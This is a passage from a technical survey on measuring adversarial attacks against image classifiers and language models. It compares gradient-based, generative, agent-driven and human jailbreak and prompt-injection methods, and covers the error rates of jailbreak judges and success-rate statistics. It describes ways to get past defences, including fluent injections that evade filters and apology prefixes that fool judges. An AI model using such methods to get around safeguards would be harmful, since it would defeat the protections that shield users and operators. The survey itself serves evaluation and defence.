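Claudini's best methods need the target's gradients, so a developer who has the model's weights can use them, but an outside tester with only query access cannot. The tester could compute suffixes on a surrogate model, but the Meta-SecAlign result is not evidence that these suffixes would transfer to the target, because that attack used Meta-SecAlign's own weights.

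The loop can work without gradients. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent edits a program that generates test prompts for language models. The program sends the prompts to the targets as an ordinary user would, and three judge models decide by majority vote whether each attempt succeeded. The agent keeps an edit only if it raises a combined score, which is based 60% on success and 40% on the variety and coverage of the attacks. Producing two sets of 200 prompts took about 15.4 hours and cost $116. On models that the agent had not worked on, one of the sets had a success rate 17 percentage points higher than that of the best existing set of prompts.

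Gautam and colleagues also measured how much the freedom to rewrite the program helped the agent. They ran three versions of the search against GPT-4.1, each for 30 rounds, and averaged the success rate over the later rounds.

| What the agent could change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 64% |
| The whole program | 79% |

Tuning therefore accounted for less of the improvement here than in Claudini, perhaps because the starting program was simpler than the published attacks in Claudini's library. Still, several of the agent's most successful changes combined techniques it had been given at the start.

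AutoRISE searches without gradients and depends on judges, so its agent can learn to exploit the judges' errors, as a trained attacker model can. Claudini's loss avoids this problem because it comes directly from the target's probabilities.

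## How generative attacks compare with gradient-based attacks

Whether generative or gradient-based attacks are stronger depends on the tester's access to the target. A tester who has the weights can optimise each input directly against the target, and a generator rarely improves on that within the same perturbation budget. A tester without access has to rely on transfer from other models, where the best generators match the best gradient-based attacks on some targets and fall well behind on others.

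### Full access to the target

A generator uses the same weights for every input, while PGD optimizes each input's perturbation separately. Haldar and Song (2023) proved in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* that a large enough network can still approximate the ideal attack as closely as desired, except on a small share of inputs. Their ideal attack follows the gradient uphill within the perturbation budget, so it may reach only a local maximum.

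The network may have to be very large. The bound on its error shrinks in proportion to

$$W^{-\omega/d}$$

where $W$ is the network's size, $\omega$ describes how smooth the ideal attack is, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. If $\omega=1$ and $d=2$, halving the bound takes a network four times as large. If $d=20$, it takes one about a million times as large. Real networks may need much less than this, but *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) also suggests limited capacity as the reason why a generator struggled to learn suitable perturbations for every input.

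Haldar and Song compared an attack network with PGD on simple two-dimensional data. The network caused fewer errors than PGD on two datasets and about as many on a third. PGD had an advantage because it could access the classifier for each new input. It also stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, while the network was trained only to raise the loss. In regression tests with larger budgets, the network was stronger than PGD.

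Results on real data are also mixed. The gradient-based iFGSM beat GENADA's generators in six of nine time-series tests, but AdvGAN beat PGD on the MNIST challenge. Each comparison used particular gradient-based attacks at particular settings, and a stronger attack might have changed the result.

### AutoAttack as the baseline

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, reduces this problem by running four attacks that need little tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) lists them:

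- Auto-PGD (APGD) with the usual cross-entropy loss. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a loss based on the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong label's. This addresses cases where a high loss still leaves the correct label on top.
- FAB, which looks for a small change that crosses the boundary between labels.
- Square Attack, which uses only the target's scores.

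An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. If a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly and the attacks between them fool it on 400 of those, its accuracy under attack is 45%.

The choice of baseline can change the comparison a lot. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one defended CIFAR-10 classifier kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. A generative attack that reduced this classifier's accuracy to 47% would look stronger than PGD but would be weaker than AutoAttack, the standard test. Another classifier in the same study, trained on FGSM examples, had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack.

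Running several attacks helps because each can break images that the others miss. Liu and colleagues attacked a defended ResNet-34 with PGD and with C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner. PGD broke 56.55% of the images and C&W broke 56.28%, but both attacks broke only 54.71%. Together they broke 58.12%, more than APGD's 57.28%. A tester can judge a generator the same way, by counting the images it breaks that AutoAttack doesn't. A generator with a lower overall success rate could still be worth running if it breaks some of those images.

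Gradient-based attacks are also still improving. On a ResNet-34 with a different defence, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 48.47% for PGD, 49.37% for APGD, 53.70% for C&W and 54.43% for their own method, SDM. In that test, a generator with a 51% success rate would beat PGD but not the best gradient-based attack.

AutoAttack is not always the best choice. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that on ImageNet, plain PGD usually came within one percentage point of a set of attacks that needed much more computation, and that APGD often did no better than PGD. Defences that process each image randomly can also disrupt AutoAttack. *ADBM* (2024) reports that PGD was stronger against such defences when it averaged the gradient over 20 random runs, possibly because randomness interferes with AutoAttack's step-size adjustment.

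Undefended classifiers are a poor basis for comparing strong attacks because they are so easy to fool. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without robust training to below 10% accuracy, so a generator that does the same has given little evidence of its strength.

### When the target's gradients mislead

White-box access does not help much if the gradients are uninformative. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct answers instead of using the ordinary loss. This raised one small network's CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by two or three points. However, adversarial examples built on ordinary classifiers still fooled the new ones, so the training had made them harder to find without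 removing them.

A generator trained on such a classifier's gradients would probably struggle as PGD did, but one trained on an ordinary surrogate might succeed. Transferring attacks from a surrogate is therefore a useful check even when the tester has the classifier's weights. Square Attack is another useful check. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that hidden or distorted gradients do not affect it.

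For a tester who can only query the target, Square Attack is also the natural baseline, as the comparison with TREMBA showed.

### A benchmark of transfer attacks

A generator's attacks might transfer well because the generator has to find patterns that work on thousands of images, whereas an attack on one image can exploit quirks of the surrogate that matter only for that image. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions.

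They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. The 13 targets were ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Most attacks took ten steps per image. The table groups the published results by type of target.

| Attack | Kind | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences | All 13 |
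|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Gradient-based | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Gradient-based | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| MEF | Gradient-based | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| DRA | Gradient-based, retrained surrogate | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| OPS | Gradient-based, transformed inputs | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| LTP | Generative | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
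| CDTP | Generative | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generative | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | Generative | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, the iterative form of FGSM, by carrying over part of each step's direction to the next. MEF looks for perturbations whose neighbours also have a high loss, so that the attack still works when the target differs slightly from the surrogate. OPS combines gradients from many transformed versions of the image and adds random perturbations. It follows a surrogate's gradient for each image, so it is gradient-based in the ordinary sense, although Wang and colleagues put it in a separate category.

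LTP trains its generator to push the surrogate's internal features away from those of the original image. It had the highest average in the table on the other convolutional networks, but it did worse than OPS on transformers and defences. These results suggest that a good generator can match the best gradient-based attacks on ordinary convolutional networks, but that a tester who wants to cover other targets should not rely on one.

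### What the averages hide

Success rates vary widely even within the grouped averages. LTP succeeded on 98.4% of images against the transformer Visformer but on only 53.5% against ViT, where OPS reached 90.6%. Among the defences, LTP reached 97.3% against HGD, which tries to remove the perturbation, but only 26.0% against DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model. A company whose product uses ViT would learn little from LTP's overall average of 75.1%.

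The overall averages also include results on ResNet-50, the surrogate model, to which many attacks had white-box access. I-FGSM succeeded there 99.6% of the time. Leaving out ResNet-50 lowers I-FGSM's average from 27.7% to 21.7%, but lowers OPS's by less than one point. Including the surrogate therefore inflates the averages of attacks that transfer badly.

On the adversarially trained target, I-FGSM had a success rate of 39.7%, LTP 41.1% and MEF 47.6%, although these attacks differ greatly on other targets. The success rate includes images that the model would have misclassified without an attack, so most of the roughly 40% is probably the model's ordinary error rate.

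*RobustBlack* (2024) supports this interpretation. On four highly robust classifiers, the transfer attack MI-FGSM succeeded less than 1% of the time, while AutoAttack, with white-box access, succeeded 26% to 28% of the time. The access level can change the ranking of defences as well as attacks. In the same study, a defence combining a robust model with a standard one did best under AutoAttack but did worse than the other top models under black-box attacks. *RobustBlack* attributes this to the standard component, which resembles the surrogates that attackers often use.

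### Did the generators compete on equal terms?

Although ResNet-50 was the default surrogate, some generators seem to have been trained using other models. GE-AdvGAN succeeded on 68.1% of images against ResNet-50 and about 90% against VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2. An attack usually works best on the model it was built on, so these results suggest that GE-AdvGAN used a different surrogate. Another generator, DSVA, trains on features from two self-supervised transformers.

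Wang and colleagues do not list each generator's training images. CDTP can be trained on paintings or cartoons and then used to attack photographs, while a generator trained on ImageNet would have learned from thousands of pictures like the test images. A per-image attack needs no training images. The benchmark therefore can't separate the effect of the generator from that of its training data.

DiffAttack's 48.2% is weak evidence about how it compares with MEF or LTP at an equal budget. Chen (2024) describes DiffAttack as an unrestricted attack, so it does not keep each pixel within 16/255 of its original value. Wang and colleagues state that budget for their tests but do not explain how they applied it to DiffAttack. Clipping the images would have weakened the attack, and leaving them unclipped would have given it a larger budget than the other attacks.

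The amount of computation may also differ widely. An attack that averages 20 gradients at each of ten steps computes 200 gradients per image, compared with ten for I-FGSM and none for a trained generator. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks succeed because of this extra computation, and they recommend that future studies report it. They also warn that comparisons across categories can be misleading, since an attacker can combine attacks from different categories. For example, GE-AdvGAN uses transformed images while training its generator.

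Whether a tester can repeat the results depends partly on the image format and the model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images in a standard format before testing them, because some studies test unrounded pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store. They also recommend recent ResNet weights, which are more robust than older ones. A report that names only "ResNet-50" does not identify which weights were tested.

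### How a weak baseline flatters a generator

LTP's average success rate is 2.7 times that of I-FGSM but lower than those of MEF, DRA and OPS. Comparing only LTP and I-FGSM would wrongly suggest that generators transfer far better than gradient-based attacks. I-FGSM is an easy baseline to choose because it is simple and almost always succeeds on the surrogate, but it fits the surrogate too closely to transfer well.

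A targeted attack tries to make a classifier output a label chosen in advance. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) introduced TTP, a generator for such attacks, and reported a 32.63% success rate when transferring them from one classifier to another. This was 16 times the rate of a per-image iterative attack, which implies that the iterative attack succeeded about 2% of the time.

Researchers then improved the per-image attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes earlier work showing that targeted attacks need many more steps than untargeted ones, and that they transfer better when they directly raise the chosen label's raw score instead of using cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks.

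| Attack | Kind | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | HGD | Other four defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Gradient-based | 19.6% | 10.8% | 32.6% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| CFM | Gradient-based | 54.7% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 0.4% | 37.7% |
| L2T | Gradient-based | 82.8% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |
| TTP | Generative | 52.3% | 24.7% | 57.8% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| M3D | Generative | 76.0% | 51.3% | 80.2% | 1.5% | 46.8% |

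TTP's average is now about twice Logit's and about half L2T's. Logit raises the raw score. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, searches for useful image transformations at each step. The generator M3D, which trains against two surrogate classifiers, clearly beat TTP and came closer to L2T.

Apart from HGD, the defences stopped nearly all of these attacks. The exception was OPS, which oddly produced the chosen label more often on the adversarially trained model (45.2%) than on the undefended VGG-16 (19.7%). A tester should reproduce that result before relying on it.

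Changing the perturbation budget can also reverse the ranking. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compared TTP with a Logit attack that also fine-tunes its result. TTP had the higher average success rate at 16/255 (64.9% against 59.1%), but the tuned attack was slightly ahead at 8/255 (30.6% against 29.5%). According to the paper, generators rely on patterns that resemble the chosen class, and these are hard to fit into a small perturbation.

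Generators can also benefit from better losses. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) used a cross-entropy loss with the scores divided by five in TTP's generator-based attack, and average targeted success rose to about 92% on the paper's own set of models. A difference attributed to using a generator may therefore come partly from the loss.

Targeted generators also need more up-front training. In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Kong and colleagues note that many methods train a separate generator for each target label, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels would take 1,000 training runs. They instead train one generator that takes a description of the label as input. L2T can aim for any label without new training.

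### Attacks on language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares four kinds of adaptive attack on defended language models: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model suggests changes, and manual attacks by human testers. It calls gradient-based text attacks unreliable because text is made of discrete tokens, and generally recommends the other three.

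Its direct comparisons are less one-sided than this advice suggests. Against one defence based on a protective prompt, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%. The paper chose a suitable attack for each defence instead of running all four against every defence, so its results do not rank the attacks in general.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 participants in a human competition together succeeded in every case. A case counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the result shows that the search missed weaknesses people could find, but not that one tester would beat the search with the same time or money.

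Newer results have weakened both conclusions. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-Red broke far more injection scenarios than human testers did. Claudini showed that coding agents have also improved gradient-based text attacks. Against Heads of Security, an agent's gradient-based attack did much better than the trained attacker models, though partly because it had white-box access.

Information about the defence also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search succeeded against one defence 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full details of its design. Against several filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user would not see. A tester should record whether an attack had access to the defence's design and confidence scores, as well as to the weights.

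Gradient-based text attacks require many model evaluations. GCG typically runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 evaluations for a 20-token suffix. PAIR needed at most 90 prompts per test goal. The two counts are not equivalent, because a GCG evaluation only computes the probability of a fixed output, while a PAIR prompt requires a full reply from the target and further work from an attacker model and a judge. Even so, an attacker could not run 256,000 evaluations unnoticed on a service with ordinary rate limits.

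*The Attacker Moves Second* gives its attackers plenty of computing power because it tests whether a defence can be broken at all. A company that also wants to know how much an attack costs needs success rates at several fixed budgets.

An attack's readability affects which defences it can test. A filter for unusual text may catch the nonsense strings that gradient-based searches often produce, but some successful injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* read like ordinary writing and contained nothing obviously harmful. A filter tested only on nonsense strings could therefore seem much more effective than it is.

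### The main kinds of attack side by side

The table describes typical versions of each attack. Reproducibility assumes that the tester saves the code, settings and random seeds.

| Attack | Access needed | One-off cost | Cost per input | Transfer | Realism | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD or AutoAttack on the target | Weights and gradients | None | Tens to thousands of gradient steps; AutoAttack also uses queries | Often poor | Small changes within a strict budget | High with the same weights |
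| Gradient-based transfer attack | A surrogate's gradients | None, or retraining the surrogate | Ten to several hundred steps, sometimes with many gradients each | Best averages in the 2026 benchmark | Changes may be visible at 16/255 | High if the surrogate's exact weights are saved |
| Perturbation generator | Gradients from the target or a surrogate during training | Training, sometimes for each label | One pass through the network | Strong on convolutional networks, uneven elsewhere | Depends on the budget; some need clipping | High with the trained weights, lower if retrained |
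| Search inside an image generator | Usually gradients from the target or a surrogate | None with a ready-made generator | Many passes through a large model | Varies; budgets are hard to compare | Often natural, but the true class may change | Needs the generator's version and human labels |
| Gradient-based text attack | Weights of the target or a surrogate | None, or an agent's search for a better method | Up to hundreds of thousands of evaluations | Uncertain | Often unreadable | High with the same weights and exact tokens |
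| Prompts refined by a language model | The target's replies | None | Tens of prompts, plus the attacker model and judge | Varies between targets | Fluent | Moderate, because hosted models change |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | The target's replies and a reward | A training run with many queries | One or a few prompts | Sometimes good on new models | Fluent but often repetitive | Needs the attacker's weights |
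| Human testers | The target's replies | Recruitment and briefing | Hours of work | Good for some attacks found on robust models | Natural | Prompts can be rerun, but the search cannot |

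## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

To calculate an attack success rate, a tester has to decide what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. Generative attacks make both decisions harder. If a perturbation changes each pixel of a robin photograph by at most 8/255, the picture almost certainly still shows a robin, so any other answer from the classifier is an error. An image generator may have drawn a different bird, in which case a different answer could be correct. With a chatbot, the tester has no correct label, because many different replies could give an attacker what they want.

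### Valid success

An attack is a valid success if the target model gets the input wrong and the attack has not changed the correct answer. For altered photographs, *SCOOTER* requires that the original have a single correct label and that the target have classified it correctly. After the attack, people must still choose that label while the target assigns another. Without the conditions on the original, an attacker could claim success with a photograph that the target already got wrong, or by switching the target's answer from one correct label to another.

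*SCOOTER* adds that people should barely notice the change. An assessment needs this condition only if the attack depends on going unnoticed. A patch that hides someone from a camera can count as a success even if it looks odd.

An image made from scratch has no original, so the tester checks whether people see the class the generator was supposed to draw. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used 364 human assessors to sort misclassified images in this way. If the generator was supposed to draw a 9, people may see a 9, a different digit or no digit. The misclassified image is a valid success only if people see a 9. If they see a 4, the target model may have classified the image correctly.

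Invalid images may become more common as targets improve. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier study in which artificial images that caused failures were more likely to be invalid when the target was a good model. This is plausible because a search must move further from ordinary images to fool a good classifier, as Zhao and colleagues found with LeNet. The raw success rate may therefore be most misleading for the best targets.

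### Correcting a raw rate with human labels

People need to label only a sample of the images. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images and the target misclassifies 400, a raw success rate of 40%. The tester picks 100 of the 400 at random, and people confirm the intended class in 70 of them. The estimated rate of valid success is $0.40\times0.70$, or 28%. With 100 labels, the confirmed share has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the valid rate for these images is probably between 24% and 32%.

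The sample has to be random, because choosing the clearest images would raise the confirmed share. It should also cover each class, since people in Song and colleagues' study confirmed far fewer of the intended 1s than of the other digits. Labelling some of the images that the target apparently got right can reveal errors that the raw rate misses. For example, if the generator drew an 8 instead of a 3 and the target answered "3", the target was wrong.

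### What FID and LPIPS can tell a tester

Automatic measures of image quality cost less than human labels, but they don't measure valid success. FID ignores the labels of the images it compares, so a generator that drew every intended 3 as an 8 and every intended 8 as a 3 could still get an excellent score.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using the internal features of a neural network. It needs an original, so it can't score an image made from scratch. A low score means the images are similar, but it doesn't guarantee that the class is unchanged, because a few extra strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. A new background might raise the score a lot without changing the object.

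*SCOOTER* cites evidence that automatic measures predict human perception poorly. In its own tests, 346 participants rated images from six attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models. None of the six met the paper's standard for changes that people don't notice. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from four of the attacks, so a model may be useful for screening images before a human study but can't replace one.

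### Judging free text

Researchers use different rules to decide which replies count as successes. Lin and colleagues note that some look for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", while others use a language model to judge the reply. A rule that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success would include a harmless reply on the wrong topic.

Human labels also depend on the rule for what counts as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted a partial answer with heavy caveats as harmful, while *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted generic or hedged answers as failed attacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. That definition also gives them a basis for grading severity.

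Even with a clear rule, a judge's errors can outnumber the real successes. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures will flag 18 real successes and 49 failures.

| True outcome | Attempts | Flagged as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 18 |
| Failure | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

The judge's flags give a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and about 73% of them are false. The 67 flags are few enough for a person to read them all and remove the false ones, but this would not recover the two successes that the judge missed.

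### How often model judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges on the same 596 replies. People had labelled about 45% of the replies harmful. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, which was trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose language models given a short instruction to act as judges. The last two columns of the table are derived from Gao's published precision, recall and accuracy.

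| Judge | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

A tester could therefore report anything from 3% to 53% for the same replies. Gao did not tune the instruction given to the language models, so better wording might have helped. Adding a refusal sentence before the harmful text reversed between 39% and 88% of the language models' correct "harmful" verdicts, so a target that apologises and then complies could look safe. The added sentence almost never reversed the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, but a gradient-based attack on the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30.

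Better-designed judges make fewer errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. The JailbreakBench judge had 85.5% accuracy on the second set, but only 64.7% of the attacks it counted as successes had succeeded. A judge that counted every attack as a failure would have had 78% accuracy on that set, because 257 of its 330 replies were failures.

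Timm and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if all three automatic scores passed. Against human labels on 600 replies, this method counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a difference in measured success rates between subjects could come partly from the judge's errors. If the average error rates held, the measured success rate would be 3.8% for a target with a true rate of 2%, and 39% for one with a true rate of 50%.

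Schwinn and colleagues reported the worst results for model judges, which did little better than chance on thousands of replies from four models. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so judges may do better on a typical set of replies. The results do suggest that a second model judge is a poor check on the first one's flags. On some requests, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

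### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula recovers the true success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write it as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the reported rate, $q_1$ is the share of successes that the judge catches, and $q_0$ is the share of failures that it correctly leaves unflagged. In the example with 1,000 attempts, this gives $(0.067+0.95-1)/(0.95+0.90-1) = 0.02$, the true rate.

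Gao suggests a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In the example, this gives 1.8%, which is slightly too low because the correction doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. A tester also has to measure precision on a sample with a realistic success rate. On a sample of 100 successes and 100 failures, the same judge would make 90 correct flags and five false ones, a precision of 95%. Multiplying 6.7% by 95% gives 6.4%, which leaves most of the error in place.

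Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ requires human labels, and measuring a low success rate precisely requires many of them. If the tester estimates $q_0$ from 100 labelled failures, the corrected rate of 2% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, even with unlimited test attempts. With 2,000 labelled failures, the margin falls to about one point. Extra labelled successes would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of $q_0$. Lee and colleagues use a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the labelling between failures and successes.

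Calibrating a judge on one target and reusing the result on another is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with judges that marked two models' exam answers. In biology, $q_0+q_1-1$ was about 0.3 lower for one model than for the other, and using the same calibration for both produced a confident comparison that ranked them in the wrong order. The correction formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. If the value is close to zero, the tester needs a better judge.

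### Repeated attempts

An attack with a small chance of success can become likely to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 63% for 100. A success rate therefore means very little without the number of attempts.

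The formula applies to a single test goal, and the chance of success per attempt differs between goals. If every goal has a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts at each can expect to achieve 63% of them. If instead one goal in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each achieve only about 10% of the goals.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how these chances vary between goals and use the result to predict success at larger budgets. If $A_n$ is the success rate after $n$ attempts, their prediction for $N$ attempts is

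$$A_N = 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A small $\alpha$ means that many goals have a very low chance of success, so the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. With $A_{100} = 60\%$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the predicted rate for 1,000 attempts is 80%. In the paper's tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the prompt's text did worse than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM with one attempt but better with 15 attempts.

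Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 100 attempts 63% of the time, even if every reply is harmless. Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that relies on many attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

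Some testers want to know whether an attack works reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time, but all five succeed only 3% of the time. A report could give either figure as the attack success rate, so it has to state the rule for counting a success.

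### What a clean result rules out

If no attempt succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the limit at 0.57% after 520 prompts without a failure. A tester would need about 30,000 such prompts to lower it to 0.01%, which is why Kaur argues that testing alone can't certify the absence of very rare failures.

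The limit assumes independent attempts. If most of the 300 prompts are variations on one idea, as with Tava's trained attackers, they provide much less evidence than 300 different prompts. The limit also applies only to inputs from the same generator at the same settings, so another generator or a person might succeed on the first attempt.

A judge that misses successful attacks raises the upper limit on the true success rate further. If the judge detects 76% of successes, the limit after 300 attempts with no detected success is about 1.3%. If it detects only 6%, as the Qwen2.5-3B judge did in Gao's test, the limit is about 17%.

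A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is secure if the attack rarely works on any model. Kaur compares how often an attack succeeds on vulnerable and acceptable models. If it breaks 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt cuts the odds that the target is vulnerable to a ninth. If it breaks 90% and 85%, a failed attempt cuts those odds by only a third. Testers can check whether the attack works by running it on a model with a known weakness.

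### Several attacks and several training runs

Worst-case scoring extends AutoAttack's rule to any set of attacks, so an input counts as robust only if none of them achieves a valid success on it. Reporting only the average success rate or that of the best single attack would understate the model's weakness, because each attack can break inputs that the others miss, as PGD and C&W did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

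The worst-case rate stays the same or rises as a tester adds attacks, so two targets can be compared only if both are tested with the same attacks and the same budgets. Four attacks with 25 attempts each give an attacker 100 chances. False successes accumulate in the same way, so it is important to check that successes are valid before combining the results.

Retraining a generator can also change the result, because training usually starts from random weights and uses the data in random order. Suppose five training runs with the same settings produce generators with success rates of 62%, 70%, 71%, 74% and 83%. The mean is 72% and the standard deviation is about eight percentage points. Testing one of these generators on 1,000 images would give a margin of error of only about three points, because it doesn't include the variation between runs.

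A tester who reports only the 83% run is reporting the best of five training runs. That may fairly represent an attacker who can afford five runs, but the report should include the cost of all five. Saving the trained weights lets someone repeat the test exactly, but it doesn't show how well the training method usually works.

### Which success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support their conclusions. The paper treats each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the chance that an attack achieves a randomly chosen goal within a given number of attempts. A comparison is meaningful only if the two underlying quantities are comparable and the test measures both accurately. The paper finds mismatches in well-known jailbreak studies that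 are similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

One study reported an 89% success rate for an attack that varies the target's sampling settings, compared with 31% for GCG. But the new attack generated 392 replies to each request and counted as successful if any of them succeeded, whereas GCG got only one reply. With 392 replies, a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, most sampling settings succeeded about 20% of the time with a single reply. More random settings did better mainly when the attack had many tries, because they gave more requests a small chance of success.

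Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a highly random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study, also with about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The comparison is approximate because the judges were not identical. Still, a new attack should clearly beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

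Some of the requests were not harmful. The same 160 included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

The judge's errors can make two equally safe targets appear to differ. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time on both targets, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge correctly identifies 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes on one target, the measured success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% on the other target, the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and attack.

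Their main examples use old models, but the arithmetic applies to any model. The criticism applies to comparisons, so it doesn't undermine a test that finds a real failure for a developer to fix. Many studies keep only the final rates, so their comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards. A tester who saves every attempt, reply and verdict can recalculate the rate later with a different judge or fewer attempts.

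## What current assessment tools test

Some assessment tools attack classifiers and other predictive models, and others attack language models and the agents built on them. For classifiers, most published catalogues contain only gradient-based and query-based attacks. For language models, a buyer needs to know whether a tool sends stored prompts or uses another language model to write new ones, but product descriptions often omit this.

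### Open-source tools for classifiers

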